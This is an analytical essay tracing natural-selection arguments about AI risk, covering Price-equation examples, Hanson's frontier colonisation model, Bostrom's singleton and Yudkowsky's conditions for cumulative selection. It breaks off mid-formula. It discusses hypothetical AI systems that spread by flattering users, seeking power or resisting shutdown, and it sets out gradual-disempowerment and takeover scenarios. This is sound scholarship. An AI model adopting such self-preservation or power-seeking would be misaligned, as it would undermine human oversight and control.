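# The decline and return of natural-selection arguments in AI risk thought, 2000 to 2025

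## What a selection argument claims, and how it differs from other arguments for AI risk

Selection arguments are a family of arguments about the long-term risks of artificial intelligence. They hold that when many AI systems, or the firms and states that run them, compete, differ from one another and leave copies, competition will spread the traits that help a system multiply, whatever anyone intends. Whether a trait helps or harms people has no direct effect on whether it spreads.

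Much of the better-known writing on AI risk starts with one very capable machine that has the wrong goal. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were writing about competition and evolution around 2000, before most of the attention went to that scenario. Arguments about competition returned in the 2020s, in work by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Dan Hendrycks and then in a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", the loss of human influence over an economy, culture and state that no longer need human participation. The extent to which selection arguments declined and returned depends partly on what counts as one, because much of the writing that sounds like a selection argument makes a different kind of argument.

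### Three conditions

Darwin described natural selection as a struggle for existence among living things. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced this account to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation). The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (heritability). While all three conditions hold, the population will change.

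The list does not include genes. Lewontin pointed out that the population would evolve in the same way whether the resemblance between parent and offspring came from chromosomes, other material in the cell or culture. The list does not include scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use and one divides faster, they are already undergoing selection, because the faster strain makes up a growing share of the whole.

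One of Lewontin's examples involves no organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original would increase more than a thousandfold in forty minutes if nothing else limited growth. Without the chemical, the mutant had no advantage, because both doubled every minute.

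Fitness is how many copies or successors a variant leaves relative to its rivals, and it depends on the environment. A fitter variant is not necessarily a more valuable one. Lewontin counted tumours as a case of selection among a body's own cells, in which fast-dividing lines crowd out normal ones, and described chemotherapy as a way of lowering the relative fitness of the dividing lines.

AI systems could easily meet Lewontin's conditions, and Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that they will, because models differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some far more than others. But the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, call these conditions a minimal definition, which populations can satisfy to very different degrees. It is harder to determine how tightly a trait is tied to copying and how faithfully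 it is passed on, and an equation helps with that.

### The Price equation, with an example

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published the equation that bears his name in 1970. For a trait that parents pass on faithfully, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

Here z is the value of the trait in each individual, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies an individual leaves divided by the population's average. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

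If ten of 1,000 AI systems carry some variant, and carriers leave 10% more copies per generation than the rest, then the 990 ordinary systems leave 990 copies and the ten carriers leave 11. The variant's share rises by about 0.1 percentage points, from 1% to 1.0989% (11 in 1,001).

The covariance gives the same increase in the variant's share. The variable z is 1 for a carrier and 0 for any other system, so its average is the variant's share, 0.01. Relative fitness, w, is a system's number of copies divided by the average number, 1.001. For a carrier, this is 1.1 ÷ 1.001, or 1.0989. Covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. The average of w × z is 0.01 × 1.0989 = 0.010989. Relative fitness averages 1, so the product of the averages is 0.01. The covariance is therefore 0.000989, or about 0.1 percentage points.

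The variant gains only a tenth of a percentage point at first, but the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, which starts at 1 to 99, grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. The variant reaches 9% of the population after 24 generations and half after about 48, when it is gaining more than two points per generation. After about 96 generations, carriers outnumber non-carriers 99 to 1. Nobody in the example has to want this, or even to know that the variant exists.

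In *Price's equation made clear*, the biologist Andy Gardner (2020) rewrites the covariance as the slope of fitness against the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. If either is zero, there is no selection on the trait. The variance is zero when all the systems are alike in the trait, and the slope is zero when the trait makes no difference to copying.

The simple form leaves out a second term, for heritability, because it assumes faithful copying. If one in ten of the carriers' copies loses the variant, selection still adds 0.099 percentage points to the variant's share in the first generation, but faulty copying takes away 0.110, so the variant becomes rarer despite its 10% advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this point in his 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* to argue that competition among companies falls well short of cumulative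 selection, which repeats over many generations and can build complex traits.

Gardner also warns that the equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is an identity and predicts nothing by itself. This applies to everything built on it. Critics have compared the equation to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner thinks this is still worth telling someone who is learning the game, and he is right, but a forecast needs facts that the equation does not contain. Anyone who says that selection will spread deceit among AI systems has to show that the deceitful ones leave more copies in some actual market or army.

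### Wants, designs and populations

Suppose several companies sell AI assistants, and one assistant flatters its users a little more than the others do. An observer might ask whether the assistant has a goal that flattery serves, or whether an engineer set out to build a flatterer. The observer might instead ask what fraction of the assistants in use five years from now will flatter their users. The answer can be "most of them" even if no assistant had such a goal and no engineer intended the result, as long as flattered customers renew their subscriptions and companies build next year's assistant from this year's best seller.

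A selection argument claims that AI systems whose behaviour supports more replication can become more common over successive generations, without any intention to reproduce. The economists Lo and Zhao (2026) make this argument in general terms in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*.

A designer's choices are one cause of a system's fitness, and the system's aims may affect how many copies it leaves. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris's model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) is useful because it keeps these factors separate while letting them interact. In the model, AI programs design their own successors. Q gives the probability that a given program will propose each possible successor, f is the computing power that people allot to each program's descendants, and x is each program's share of the population. The model leaves out what programs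 want, because Harris treats the successors a program proposes as a mechanical result of its code and the computer it runs on.

People control f in this model but not x, because x also depends on Q. Harris shows that without further assumptions, average fitness need not rise and can even fall towards zero, for instance when each program designs a single successor slightly less fit than itself. Very few conclusions therefore follow just from calling a process "evolution".

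*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), Bostrom's best-known paper on machine motives, lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent machine will try to do. If its designers are competent, one can look at the goal they meant to give it. If it began as a copy of a human mind, one can look at that human. Failing both, one can work out what almost any goal would give it reason to do. All three concern one machine and where its aims come from. None considers what would survive a long competition among machines, which shows how easily the population can be overlooked. Bostrom did write "at least three", and he had published an essay on undirected evolution eight years earlier, so ignorance can hardly explain the omission.

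### One machine without rivals

The last of Bostrom's methods rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued for a similar claim in 2008. Omohundro (2016) later simplified the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reasoning that a robot built to play chess well should try to stay on because it cannot play once someone has switched it off.

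Boudry and Friederich place Omohundro's argument in a separate family from selection arguments. If the chess robot were the only AI ever built and nobody copied it, Omohundro's argument would still apply, because it requires only a goal, some foresight and an off switch. A selection argument would not apply, because with one machine there is no variation, the covariance is zero, and there is no later generation for a trait to spread through.

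The reverse case would be a million small programs on badly maintained servers, none of which has a goal or can plan. Some happen to be harder to delete than others, and administrators rebuild broken servers by copying whatever is still running. After enough rounds, most of the programs will be hard to delete, so a kind of self-preservation will have spread through the population without any program aiming at it.

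The two arguments can also lead to opposite predictions. The chess robot has an instrumental reason to resist being switched off. But if buyers return the robots that resist, and manufacturers copy the ones that buyers keep, robots that don't resist will become more common.

The arguments have different premises, so they have different weak points. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that defenders of instrumental convergence shift between claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power, and a much stronger one is that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because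 he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

That is a good objection to the inference from "useful" to "pursued", but it does not affect selection arguments. A population might begin with almost all its agents sharing Thorstad's scruples and still end up with few that do, if agents that rob leave more copies of themselves. If the authorities shut the robbers down, scruples spread instead. Whether a selection argument succeeds depends on which of these cases describes the environment, and a theory of what a rational agent would want does not settle that.

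The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to instrumental convergence. Tarsney models an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks the option with the best probability-weighted outcome by its own standards, and he treats its final goals as if they were drawn at random. He finds that power is a convergent goal for such agents. But many of the options an agent might face cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's final goals, so this finding often predicts little. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

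A selection argument can support a premise of an instrumental argument, namely that advanced agents maximise expected utility. The selection argument, which Tarsney's paper mentions in a footnote, is that agents that do otherwise expose themselves to sure losses, and that optimisation will eliminate them. Tarsney is sceptical of it.

### Takeoff, singletons and multipolar scenarios

Selection can act on advanced AI systems only if there is a population of them, which depends on how they arrive. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI that happens too quickly for rivals to catch up or institutions to respond.

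Bostrom coined the term singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. A singleton may contain many agents with different goals, so it need not end variation or copying, but it can set the terms on which its members multiply.

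In a multipolar scenario, many powerful agents compete and none controls the rest. Selection needs this competition, but it also needs heritability. Competitors could struggle for centuries without evolving much if their successors did not resemble them.

### The texts in order

The idea dates back to Samuel Butler's article "Darwin among the Machines", published in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. The philosopher Nick Land began writing about machines and capital in the 1990s. Hanson's paper on competition in space colonisation, "Burning the Cosmic Commons", dates from 1998. Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" came out in 2004, and his note on singletons in 2005.

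Yudkowsky's essay on corporations and nanodevices appeared in 2007, and Omohundro's paper on the basic AI drives appeared in 2008. Bostrom published "The Superintelligent Will" in 2012 and his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, about an economy of copied human minds, came out in 2016.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posted "What Failure Looks Like" in 2019, and Critch's essay on multipolar failure followed in 2021. Effective accelerationism, a movement that favours faster technological development, began in 2022. Hendrycks's paper appeared in 2023. Jan Kulveit and colleagues released "Gradual Disempowerment" in 2025, and Boudry and Friederich replied to Hendrycks the same year. Harris's model dates from April 2026 and Lo and Zhao's from November.

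## Bostrom's 2004 case that undirected evolution could remove what people value

Bostrom's argument about evolution closely resembles a model of space colonisation that Hanson wrote six years earlier. Hanson's model is simpler because all the colonists compete only for a place at the front.

### Hanson's race to the frontier

Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. Some astronomers had already offered optimistic selection arguments. Michael Papagiannis expected the limits of growth to eliminate civilisations that kept expanding, leaving only "stable, highly ethical and spiritual" ones. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) used an economic model instead of such intuitions and reached nearly the opposite result.

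In the model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. The longer a colony waits, the more seeds it can afford. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy most of them on the way. If a colony launches N seeds, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive the trip, the average number of successors it leaves is:

G = N / A

If a lineage's seeds travel a distance x each generation and take time T from one landing to the next, the lineage advances at speed x/T. A lineage with G below 1 dies out, so the leading edge consists of the lineages with the highest x/T among those with G of at least 1.

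Hanson shows that at a stable leading edge G, the number of successors each colony leaves, is exactly 1. Suppose one seed arrives for every 500 launched, and colonists wait until they can launch 1,000, so that each colony leaves two successors. A variant that leaves as soon as it can launch 500 has only one successor, but that one lands earlier. Over many generations the variant's descendants pull ahead and get the empty oases, because whoever lands first keeps them.

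This leaves frontier colonists no resources to spare for anything else. A colony that devoted a tenth of its resources to art would launch later or launch fewer seeds, and either way its descendants would fall behind the frontier, even if all the founders had loved art. Hanson assumes only that colonists' values differ or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the process runs for long enough.

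The pressure on seed design is just as severe. If seeds die at a constant rate per unit of distance, halving that rate reduces the number that must leave for one to arrive to its square root. Where a trillion plain seeds would be needed, a million of these tougher ones would be enough, so frontier colonists would spend up to a million times as much on each.

Most of the colonised universe eventually lies far behind the front. Hanson expects that stragglers who keep their ancestors' preferences will try to catch up rather than build lasting civilisations. He compares this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Resources that grow too slowly to help a racing colonist stay where they are, which would explain why the stars near Earth still shine with almost all their light.

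Much depends on the stragglers keeping those preferences. Selection at the front does not act on colonists who have left it for good, and others may arrive later with different aims. In an April 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson agreed that mutant "squatters" might plausibly follow the pioneers and said he had not modelled them. The paper lists slower waves of colonists as perhaps its most serious omission. A second wave travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed would still cover about half the volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49), so the omission could concern a very large part of the universe.

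The model also assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis. Hanson defended this in another post in the same 1998 thread by arguing that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Colonists in his model make short hops, so selection has many generations to work on. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with long-range colonisation, which takes few generations and might therefore lead to different strategies. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) said outright that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

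### Evolution need not move towards what people value

Bostrom had commented on Hanson's paper and later cited it as describing a related danger. In his own essay, *The future of human evolution* (2004), he warned that "freewheeling" evolution might continue to produce complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. The essay began as a 2001 working paper, which he outlined in eleven steps in an appendix to *Existential Risks* (2002), his paper on disasters that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He called the outline a suggestive narrative and did not claim it was a rigorous proof.

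Bostrom starts with the common impression that evolution makes progress. Life on Earth did go from simple replicators to human beings, but he objects that this is a single, biased case. A planet where evolution never got past bacteria would have no observers, so any observers would find a history like ours behind them whether such histories were common or extremely rare.

This undercuts the idea that evolution reliably produces complexity. Bostrom's 2004 essay needs a further argument, because the dystopias it describes are already complex and intelligent but lack value. The argument that such dystopias are possible depends on fitness and goodness being different properties. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, thinks it would be strange if the two were perfectly correlated, though he adds that today's world contains many good things and is largely a product of evolution.

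His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were also less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen this, and nobody was in a position to choose. How bad the outcome was depends on the period considered, since everything later built on farming also counts.

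So the premise establishes a possibility but not its probability. Bostrom makes a similarly modest claim in the singleton note, where he writes that there is "no firm reason" to suppose that evolutionary pressures will always push in desirable directions.

### Minds that can be copied could evolve quickly

People are still evolving, but slowly. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control. Hutterite women have nine children on average, and the group has grown even though many members leave. Bostrom expects that if present conditions lasted long enough, humans in general would come to want big families and dislike contraceptives. But a human generation takes at least about fifteen years, and conditions will change long before that happens.

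Software minds could reproduce much faster than humans. Bostrom calls a human mind copied into a computer an "upload"; Hanson calls it an em. In a longer version of *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom estimates that an upload could replicate in perhaps minutes or hours, the time it takes to copy a large program, and each copy would start with all the skills of the original. Unless something limited reproduction, the population would soon strain the available resources, as Malthus feared would happen with humans. The 2002 outline adds that such minds could foresee what competition will reward and modify themselves before they lose to competitors.

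Fast copying alone does not produce evolution, because perfect copies all share the original's values. Variation would have to come from different originals or from editing. Minds that could foresee a drift in their values might also prevent it. Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems could use digital error correction to preserve complex values indefinitely, and could return to an earlier version of themselves if their goals drifted. Whether that would protect them depends on whether they could compete with minds that accept change.

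In January 2004, Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list that limited resources produce selection only under further conditions, including frequent death to free up those resources. Metzger (2004), in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, replied that many single-celled organisms have no appreciable limit on their lifespan and still evolve. Metzger was right that selection can proceed without deaths, but Yudkowsky's condition matters once every computer is occupied. A new mind can then run only if an existing one gives up its place, which depends largely on who owns the computers.

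### Those with hobbies fall behind

Bostrom calls any less than optimally productive use of resources a "hobby". Agents that spend some of their resources on hobbies are at a disadvantage against agents that spend none.

Bostrom argues that the evolution of play does not show that competition will preserve enjoyment. Play was presumably adaptive for humans and other primates, and therefore productive in his sense, but what is adaptive for minds in computers could be something that nobody now values. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, illustrated the point with "Spiegelman's monster", an RNA strand that shed what it no longer needed and outcompeted the original. Sotala argues that technology similarly loosens the constraints on people, who will be tempted to discard whatever those constraints once made necessary.

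Bostrom distinguishes between being outcompeted in relative terms and in absolute terms. Suppose hobbyists and non-hobbyists start with equal wealth, and hobbies reduce annual growth from 10% to 9%. After a century the hobbyists hold only 29% of the total wealth, but they are about 5,500 times as rich as when they started. After five centuries their share is about 1%, but their wealth is still growing by 9% a year.

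If everyone's property were secure, the hobbyists could go on like this. Bostrom leaves open whether this would be an existential disaster. It would be if the types that came to own nearly everything had no value and enough potential were lost. Without secure property, more efficient competitors could take what the hobbyists had, and the hobbyists might become extinct. Bostrom thought that near-perfect enforcement of property rights over cosmic distances would be hard, which agrees with Hanson's assumption about empty oases.

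The one-point gap in growth is an assumption, and many practices that look costly survive today. Assadi mentions, for example, that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He suspects that the freedom to keep such practices may be temporary. Incomes are far above subsistence now, but they cannot keep growing forever on fixed resources. Technology also changes so fast that no set of institutions has time to win out before conditions change again. If progress slowed, selection would have more time to work, and small handicaps would start to matter.

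Consciousness is the most disturbing of the possible losses, and the argument that it would disappear is the weakest. The 2002 outline says only that the adaptive activities of the future may not involve any consciousness. When Bostrom announced the finished essay in 2004, members of a mailing list on superhuman intelligence were arguing about this point. Jeff Medina thought that engineering experience out of the mind would gain nothing of value, and observed that blind people are not fitter than sighted people. Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, answered that subjective experience comes from poor introspection and irrational shortcuts, and that a design restricted to it would be substantially less efficient.

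Neither Medina nor Wilson had much evidence. A blind person lacks visual information as well as visual experience, so Medina's comparison cannot show what experience alone contributes. Wilson's claim follows only if experience is a flaw in self-knowledge, which is a contested theory of consciousness. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Wilson's claim. Losing art, friendship and leisure would be bad enough, and these, at least, clearly take time and resources.

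### Changing the fitness function

A fitness function is the rule that relates a type's traits to the number of copies it leaves. Bostrom proposes changing that rule deliberately, for instance by taxing the non-hobbyists. In the example above, while the two groups are equally wealthy, an annual transfer of half a percent of wealth from non-hobbyists to hobbyists would bring both to 9.5% growth. In the Price equation, the slope of fitness against having hobbies would then be zero, so selection would no longer act on the trait.

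A single society cannot solve the problem with such a tax. If it grows at 9.5% a year and a neighbour that starts equally rich, but has no hobbies or subsidies, grows at 10%, the neighbour will have more than nine-tenths of their combined wealth after five centuries. The tax stops selection among individuals, but selection among societies then favours those without it. Bostrom concludes that directed evolution may require a singleton. In the 2004 essay's abstract, he again qualifies his claim, calling a globally coordinated policy the only possible remedy "under certain conditions".

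Assadi's paper is a useful test of that conclusion. He defines an evolutionary future as one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, and he finds three things that could prevent it, including a world government, which is the most obvious, and strong coordination among independent parties. In the 1970s, for example, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved one spot along each day and policed the system themselves. Governments have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

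Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to cover much of this apparent counterexample. In his note on singletons, he allows that a moral code could be one if everybody adopted it, it enforced itself, and it produced coordinated behaviour at the level of world society. A worldwide version of the Alanya scheme might qualify. But under such a broad definition, "only a singleton can prevent this" nearly means that only global coordination can achieve global coordination.

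Assadi's third possibility, a strong advantage for defenders, is an exception. If a group can hold its territory against more efficient rivals, it can ignore them. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans were in this position before ships could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies from one another. People who care about art might compete as ruthlessly as everyone else until they are safe, and only then turn to what they value. This is a reply to Hanson as well as Bostrom, because postponing art does not slow colonists at the frontier. But they would need to keep their values throughout the race and be willing to wait a very long time.

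Assadi assumes that competition will determine the future if none of the three barriers holds, and uses this to derive a lower bound on the probability of that outcome. Suppose someone gives even odds that no world government forms, even odds that other coordination then fails too, and even odds that defence then has no strong advantage. They should put the chance of an evolutionary future at one in eight or more, leaving aside extinction and takeover by AI. The figures are arbitrary, but anyone who dismisses the danger has to be very confident in at least one of the barriers.

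### The price of a singleton

The singleton note lists four coordination problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. Two were described above. One is a colonisation race that burns up the cosmic commons, for which Bostrom cites Hanson's model. The other is evolution towards dystopia, which a singleton could prevent by "deliberately reshaping the fitness function". The remaining two are arms races and extreme inequality, such as one state or elite gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against everyone else.

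Bostrom did not think a singleton was a safe remedy. "If a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad", he wrote. In a divided world, a state that ruins its economy may lose ground to its competitors, its people may emigrate, and reformers can copy better-run societies. A singleton has no outside competitor, and with good enough surveillance and mind-control technology it might never face a successful revolt. It could also add layers of bureaucracy, and an attempt to create one by force might start a war.

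These drawbacks complicate the original argument, because the competition that puts hobbyists at a disadvantage does the same to tyrants and fools, and stopping it everywhere would protect them all. Bostrom partly answers this by suggesting that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself. The singleton would then have to decide which kinds of failure competition should still weed out, and get those decisions right for as long as it lasted.

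Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, citing the growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international institutions. Assadi accepts this trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. He adds that even a world government lasting a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth has left. Duration matters to Bostrom's argument because selection could resume as soon as the singleton broke up.

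In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom also argued for acting early, because the evolutionary process or a colonisation race could prove difficult or impossible to halt once under way, and the only feasible protection may be to keep it from starting. The same paper lists a "badly programmed superintelligence" that takes over the world as a separate danger. Bostrom had therefore described both dangers by 2002, years before the forecast of a fast takeoff came to dominate the subject and before he returned to the prospect of many competing minds in *Superintelligence*.

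Bostrom also connected the selection argument to superintelligence, a link that later accounts of two rival schools tend to miss. He treated the argument as a reason to want one supreme agency, or "singleton", and his outline names a friendly superintelligence as one example. Wilson drew a similar moral in the 2004 discussion. He warned that minds that gave up subjective experience for efficiency could end up filling the universe with selfish replicators, and that this prospect justified "Bostrom's singleton" unless an AI first worked out what humanity collectively wanted. For readers who expected the singleton to be a machine, the danger of undirected evolution made it more important to give that machine the right goals.

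## Why designed minds were expected to lack evolved drives

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explains why Yudkowsky did not expect every intelligent mind to put itself first. He argued that natural selection made people selfish, and that a designed mind has no such history. If all intelligent minds did become selfish, giving a machine the right goals would be close to hopeless. Yudkowsky wrote the book-length manual for the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It calls an AI "Friendly" if it benefits people and does not harm them, even once it is far more intelligent than they are. The manual discusses natural selection throughout, mostly to explain human beings.

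### The AI that gets punched in the nose

Yudkowsky asks what an AI would do if somebody punched it in the nose. In a human, adrenaline flows and the hands form fists before any conscious thought. A young AI has no such reflexes, and might conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. If it knew a little more about people, it might ask whether the punch served some purpose, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often.

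People are less likely to hit someone who hits back, but this benefit is hard to work out from nothing because the only obvious effect of hitting back is a second injury. An AI would have to understand that the first blow was deliberate and that attackers consider the risk of retaliation. Human ancestors did not need to understand this, because selection gave them the reflex to hit back. Yudkowsky calls such a reflex a complex functional adaptation, meaning a trait with several parts that have to work together. He thought such traits would not appear in source code by themselves.

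Yudkowsky's opponents argued that if retaliation is useful, a clever AI will notice and give itself the instinct. Yudkowsky replied that instincts suit slow brains. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, so a brain has to prepare its reactions in advance, whereas a processor running at two billion steps a second can work out each time whether to retaliate. A built-in reflex might make the AI 1% faster, but it would also make the AI retaliate when doing so conflicted with its other goals. The AI would therefore judge the reflex not worth having and would retaliate only as a means to other ends.

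Yudkowsky treats selfishness in the same way. Human motives centre on the whole person because the whole person was what reproduced. Selection therefore added the self-centred goal system, and a designer who leaves it out has not suppressed anything. An AI would still look after its memory and code when its goals required them. He compares this to his own computer, which serves many of his purposes but which he does not value for its own sake.

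This argument assumes that a mind's contents come either from evolution or from a programmer. In a footnote, Yudkowsky allowed for another source. He wrote that a fairly stupid AI could pick up "punch back" from human literature, though it might just as well start choking the person who hit it, or cry and complain of being unloved. The footnote fits today's language models better than the main text does, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. They can reproduce human patterns of resentment or self-regard that neither programmers nor evolution gave them. The lack of an evolutionary history is therefore weaker evidence of alien motives than it seemed in 2001. This doesn't help the selection argument much, because the models acquire these patterns by imitating people, not by competing to survive.

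### Whether selfish AIs would win anyway

Yudkowsky also answered a selection argument. Some thinkers expected a community of selfish AIs to outcompete a community of Friendly ones, as capitalist economies had outperformed communist ones, because competition moves resources to whoever uses them best. He replied that Friendly AIs can deliberately move resources to the most effective thinkers if that works, and can also trade and bargain. Selfish AIs have fewer options because they can use only arrangements that benefit each member individually.

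This is a good reply about two separate communities, each with its own shared outlook, but it is less convincing about a mixed population. There, a Friendly AI that uses resources to help people has less left for growth than a neighbour that doesn't, which puts it in the same position as Bostrom's hobbyists. Yudkowsky also argued that even if Friendliness did reduce performance, a responsible builder should accept the loss, because a selfish AI is too great a threat. That is sound advice for a project with no close rival, but if there are a hundred projects, the builders who follow it may lose their customers to those who don't.

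Yudkowsky disliked evolution as a way of building AI, and his example helps correct careless selection arguments. Suppose a programmer copies an AI many times, mutates the copies at random and keeps whichever ones win at chess. Yudkowsky expected the descendants to evolve an instinct for protecting their pawns but not their own memory, because chess games endanger only the pawns. They would not evolve a wish to reproduce either, because winning is the only way to get copied and a separate wish for copies would change nothing. But this kind of breeding would also remove any moral restraint that the games did not test, and Yudkowsky could think of no way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe.

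He even considered AIs that reproduce by buying their own computers in an ordinary economy. If they started out Friendly, he thought, they could screen each new design for harmful changes and keep copies of the original AI to detect gradual drift. Humans were the product of "unopposed evolution" and could not read their own source code. He called the build-up of undetected failures in a community of such AIs "unlikely verging on the absurd". His argument assumes that the community starts out Friendly and that its members can detect a harmful change in code. He also left out outside competitors that do no screening.

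### Six conditions for cumulative selection

Yudkowsky's 2007 post, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, begins with a quotation from Perry Metzger, his opponent in the mailing-list dispute of 2004. Metzger thought that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation", because limited resources and competitors that pass on their characteristics always create selection pressure. Yudkowsky wanted to know how much pressure. For selection to build complex adaptations, he listed six conditions:

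1. The entities replicate.
2. Their characteristics vary substantially.
3. Their rates of reproduction vary substantially.
4. Characteristics and reproduction stay correlated.
5. Characteristics pass down long lines of descent with high fidelity.
6. New individuals frequently make up a significant part of the breeding population.

All six conditions have to hold through many iterations. A summary in a later reposting of the essay adds another condition, a continuing source of new variation, because selection uses up existing variation.

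Yudkowsky had worked out what "many" means earlier that month, in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. Suppose one individual in a population of 100,000 has a new mutation, and carriers leave 3% more offspring on average. The first few carriers may leave no offspring through bad luck, so most such mutations disappear. The chance that this one becomes universal is about twice its advantage, or 6%. If it does spread, the average time it takes is:

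Generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s

Here N is the population size and s is the advantage. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is 11.51, so the time is 2 × 11.51 ÷ 0.03, or about 768 generations. A population of 500,000 would take about 875. Halving the advantage to 1.5% has a much larger effect, doubling the figure for 100,000 individuals to about 1,535.

An adaptation with many parts takes even longer. A gene that is useful only alongside another gives little advantage until the other has become common, so the waiting times add up. Genes can last through these waits because DNA copying makes only about one error per hundred million bases per generation. Over 768 generations, a given base has less than one chance in 100,000 of changing.

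Firms compete, and some go bankrupt or spin off new firms, but the new firms do not resemble their parents closely enough to evolve by natural selection. Much of a firm's character comes from its senior people, who cannot be copied into a new firm. If each spin-off kept half of what made its parent unusual, only a sixteenth would remain after four generations. Yudkowsky added that even if firms copied themselves perfectly, they would have had at most ten generations so far.

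He granted that bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but selective survival does not require inheritance. For example, a star that burns longer is more likely to be visible tonight, yet it does not pass its long life on to other stars. The contributions of selection and human design can be compared in bits, where each halving of the candidates counts as one bit. If one firm in eight survives, selection has supplied three bits. If a business plan takes a thousand bits to describe, nearly all of that information must have come from the people who wrote it.

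Readers objected in the comments that firms copy one another's ideas without any parent or child, and one suggested that it is the business plan that evolves. Another answered that plans change too much as they pass from one mind to the next. That seems right for strategy and company culture. But as a further comment pointed out, it is wrong for the digital documents and computer programs that firms also share, since a program can pass between firms without error.

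Nanodevices here are hypothetical molecular machines that build copies of themselves. They could easily meet the heritability condition, so Yudkowsky focused on variation. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had suggested encrypting each device's instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. A miscopied device would then fail completely instead of working slightly differently. If every working device is identical, the covariance in the Price equation is zero and selection cannot act. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, also held that replicators without variability cannot evolve.

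That survey also mentions a gap in the defence. A badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same fault, even though the blueprint never changes. Yudkowsky compared such faults to prions, the misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold, and doubted that they would often affect the speed of copying. He imagined a fault that cut copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. With an advantage of about one part in a hundred million, the formula gives billions of generations for the fault to spread. Devices that doubled in number each generation would use up the atoms in the visible universe in fewer than 270 generations. After that, new devices could appear only as old ones broke up, and Yudkowsky expected machines made of diamond to last.

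### When one mutation is enough

The best reply to the post also came from a commenter, who accepted that the six conditions may be necessary for complex structures but pointed out that important results can come from much less. Suppose designers build nanobots that keep replicating until a separate circuit stops them, and a mutation leaves one nanobot's offspring without a working circuit. The mutant has gained no complex new ability, but a single step of selection is enough to make it a disaster. If its descendants double every 1,000 seconds while the other nanobots have stopped, 30 doublings will produce about a billion of them in a little over eight hours.

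An advantage that large also improves the odds of getting started. The rule that a mutation's chance is twice its advantage works only for small advantages, as a reader explained in a later discussion of the formula, which gives a fuller version:

P(fixation) = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

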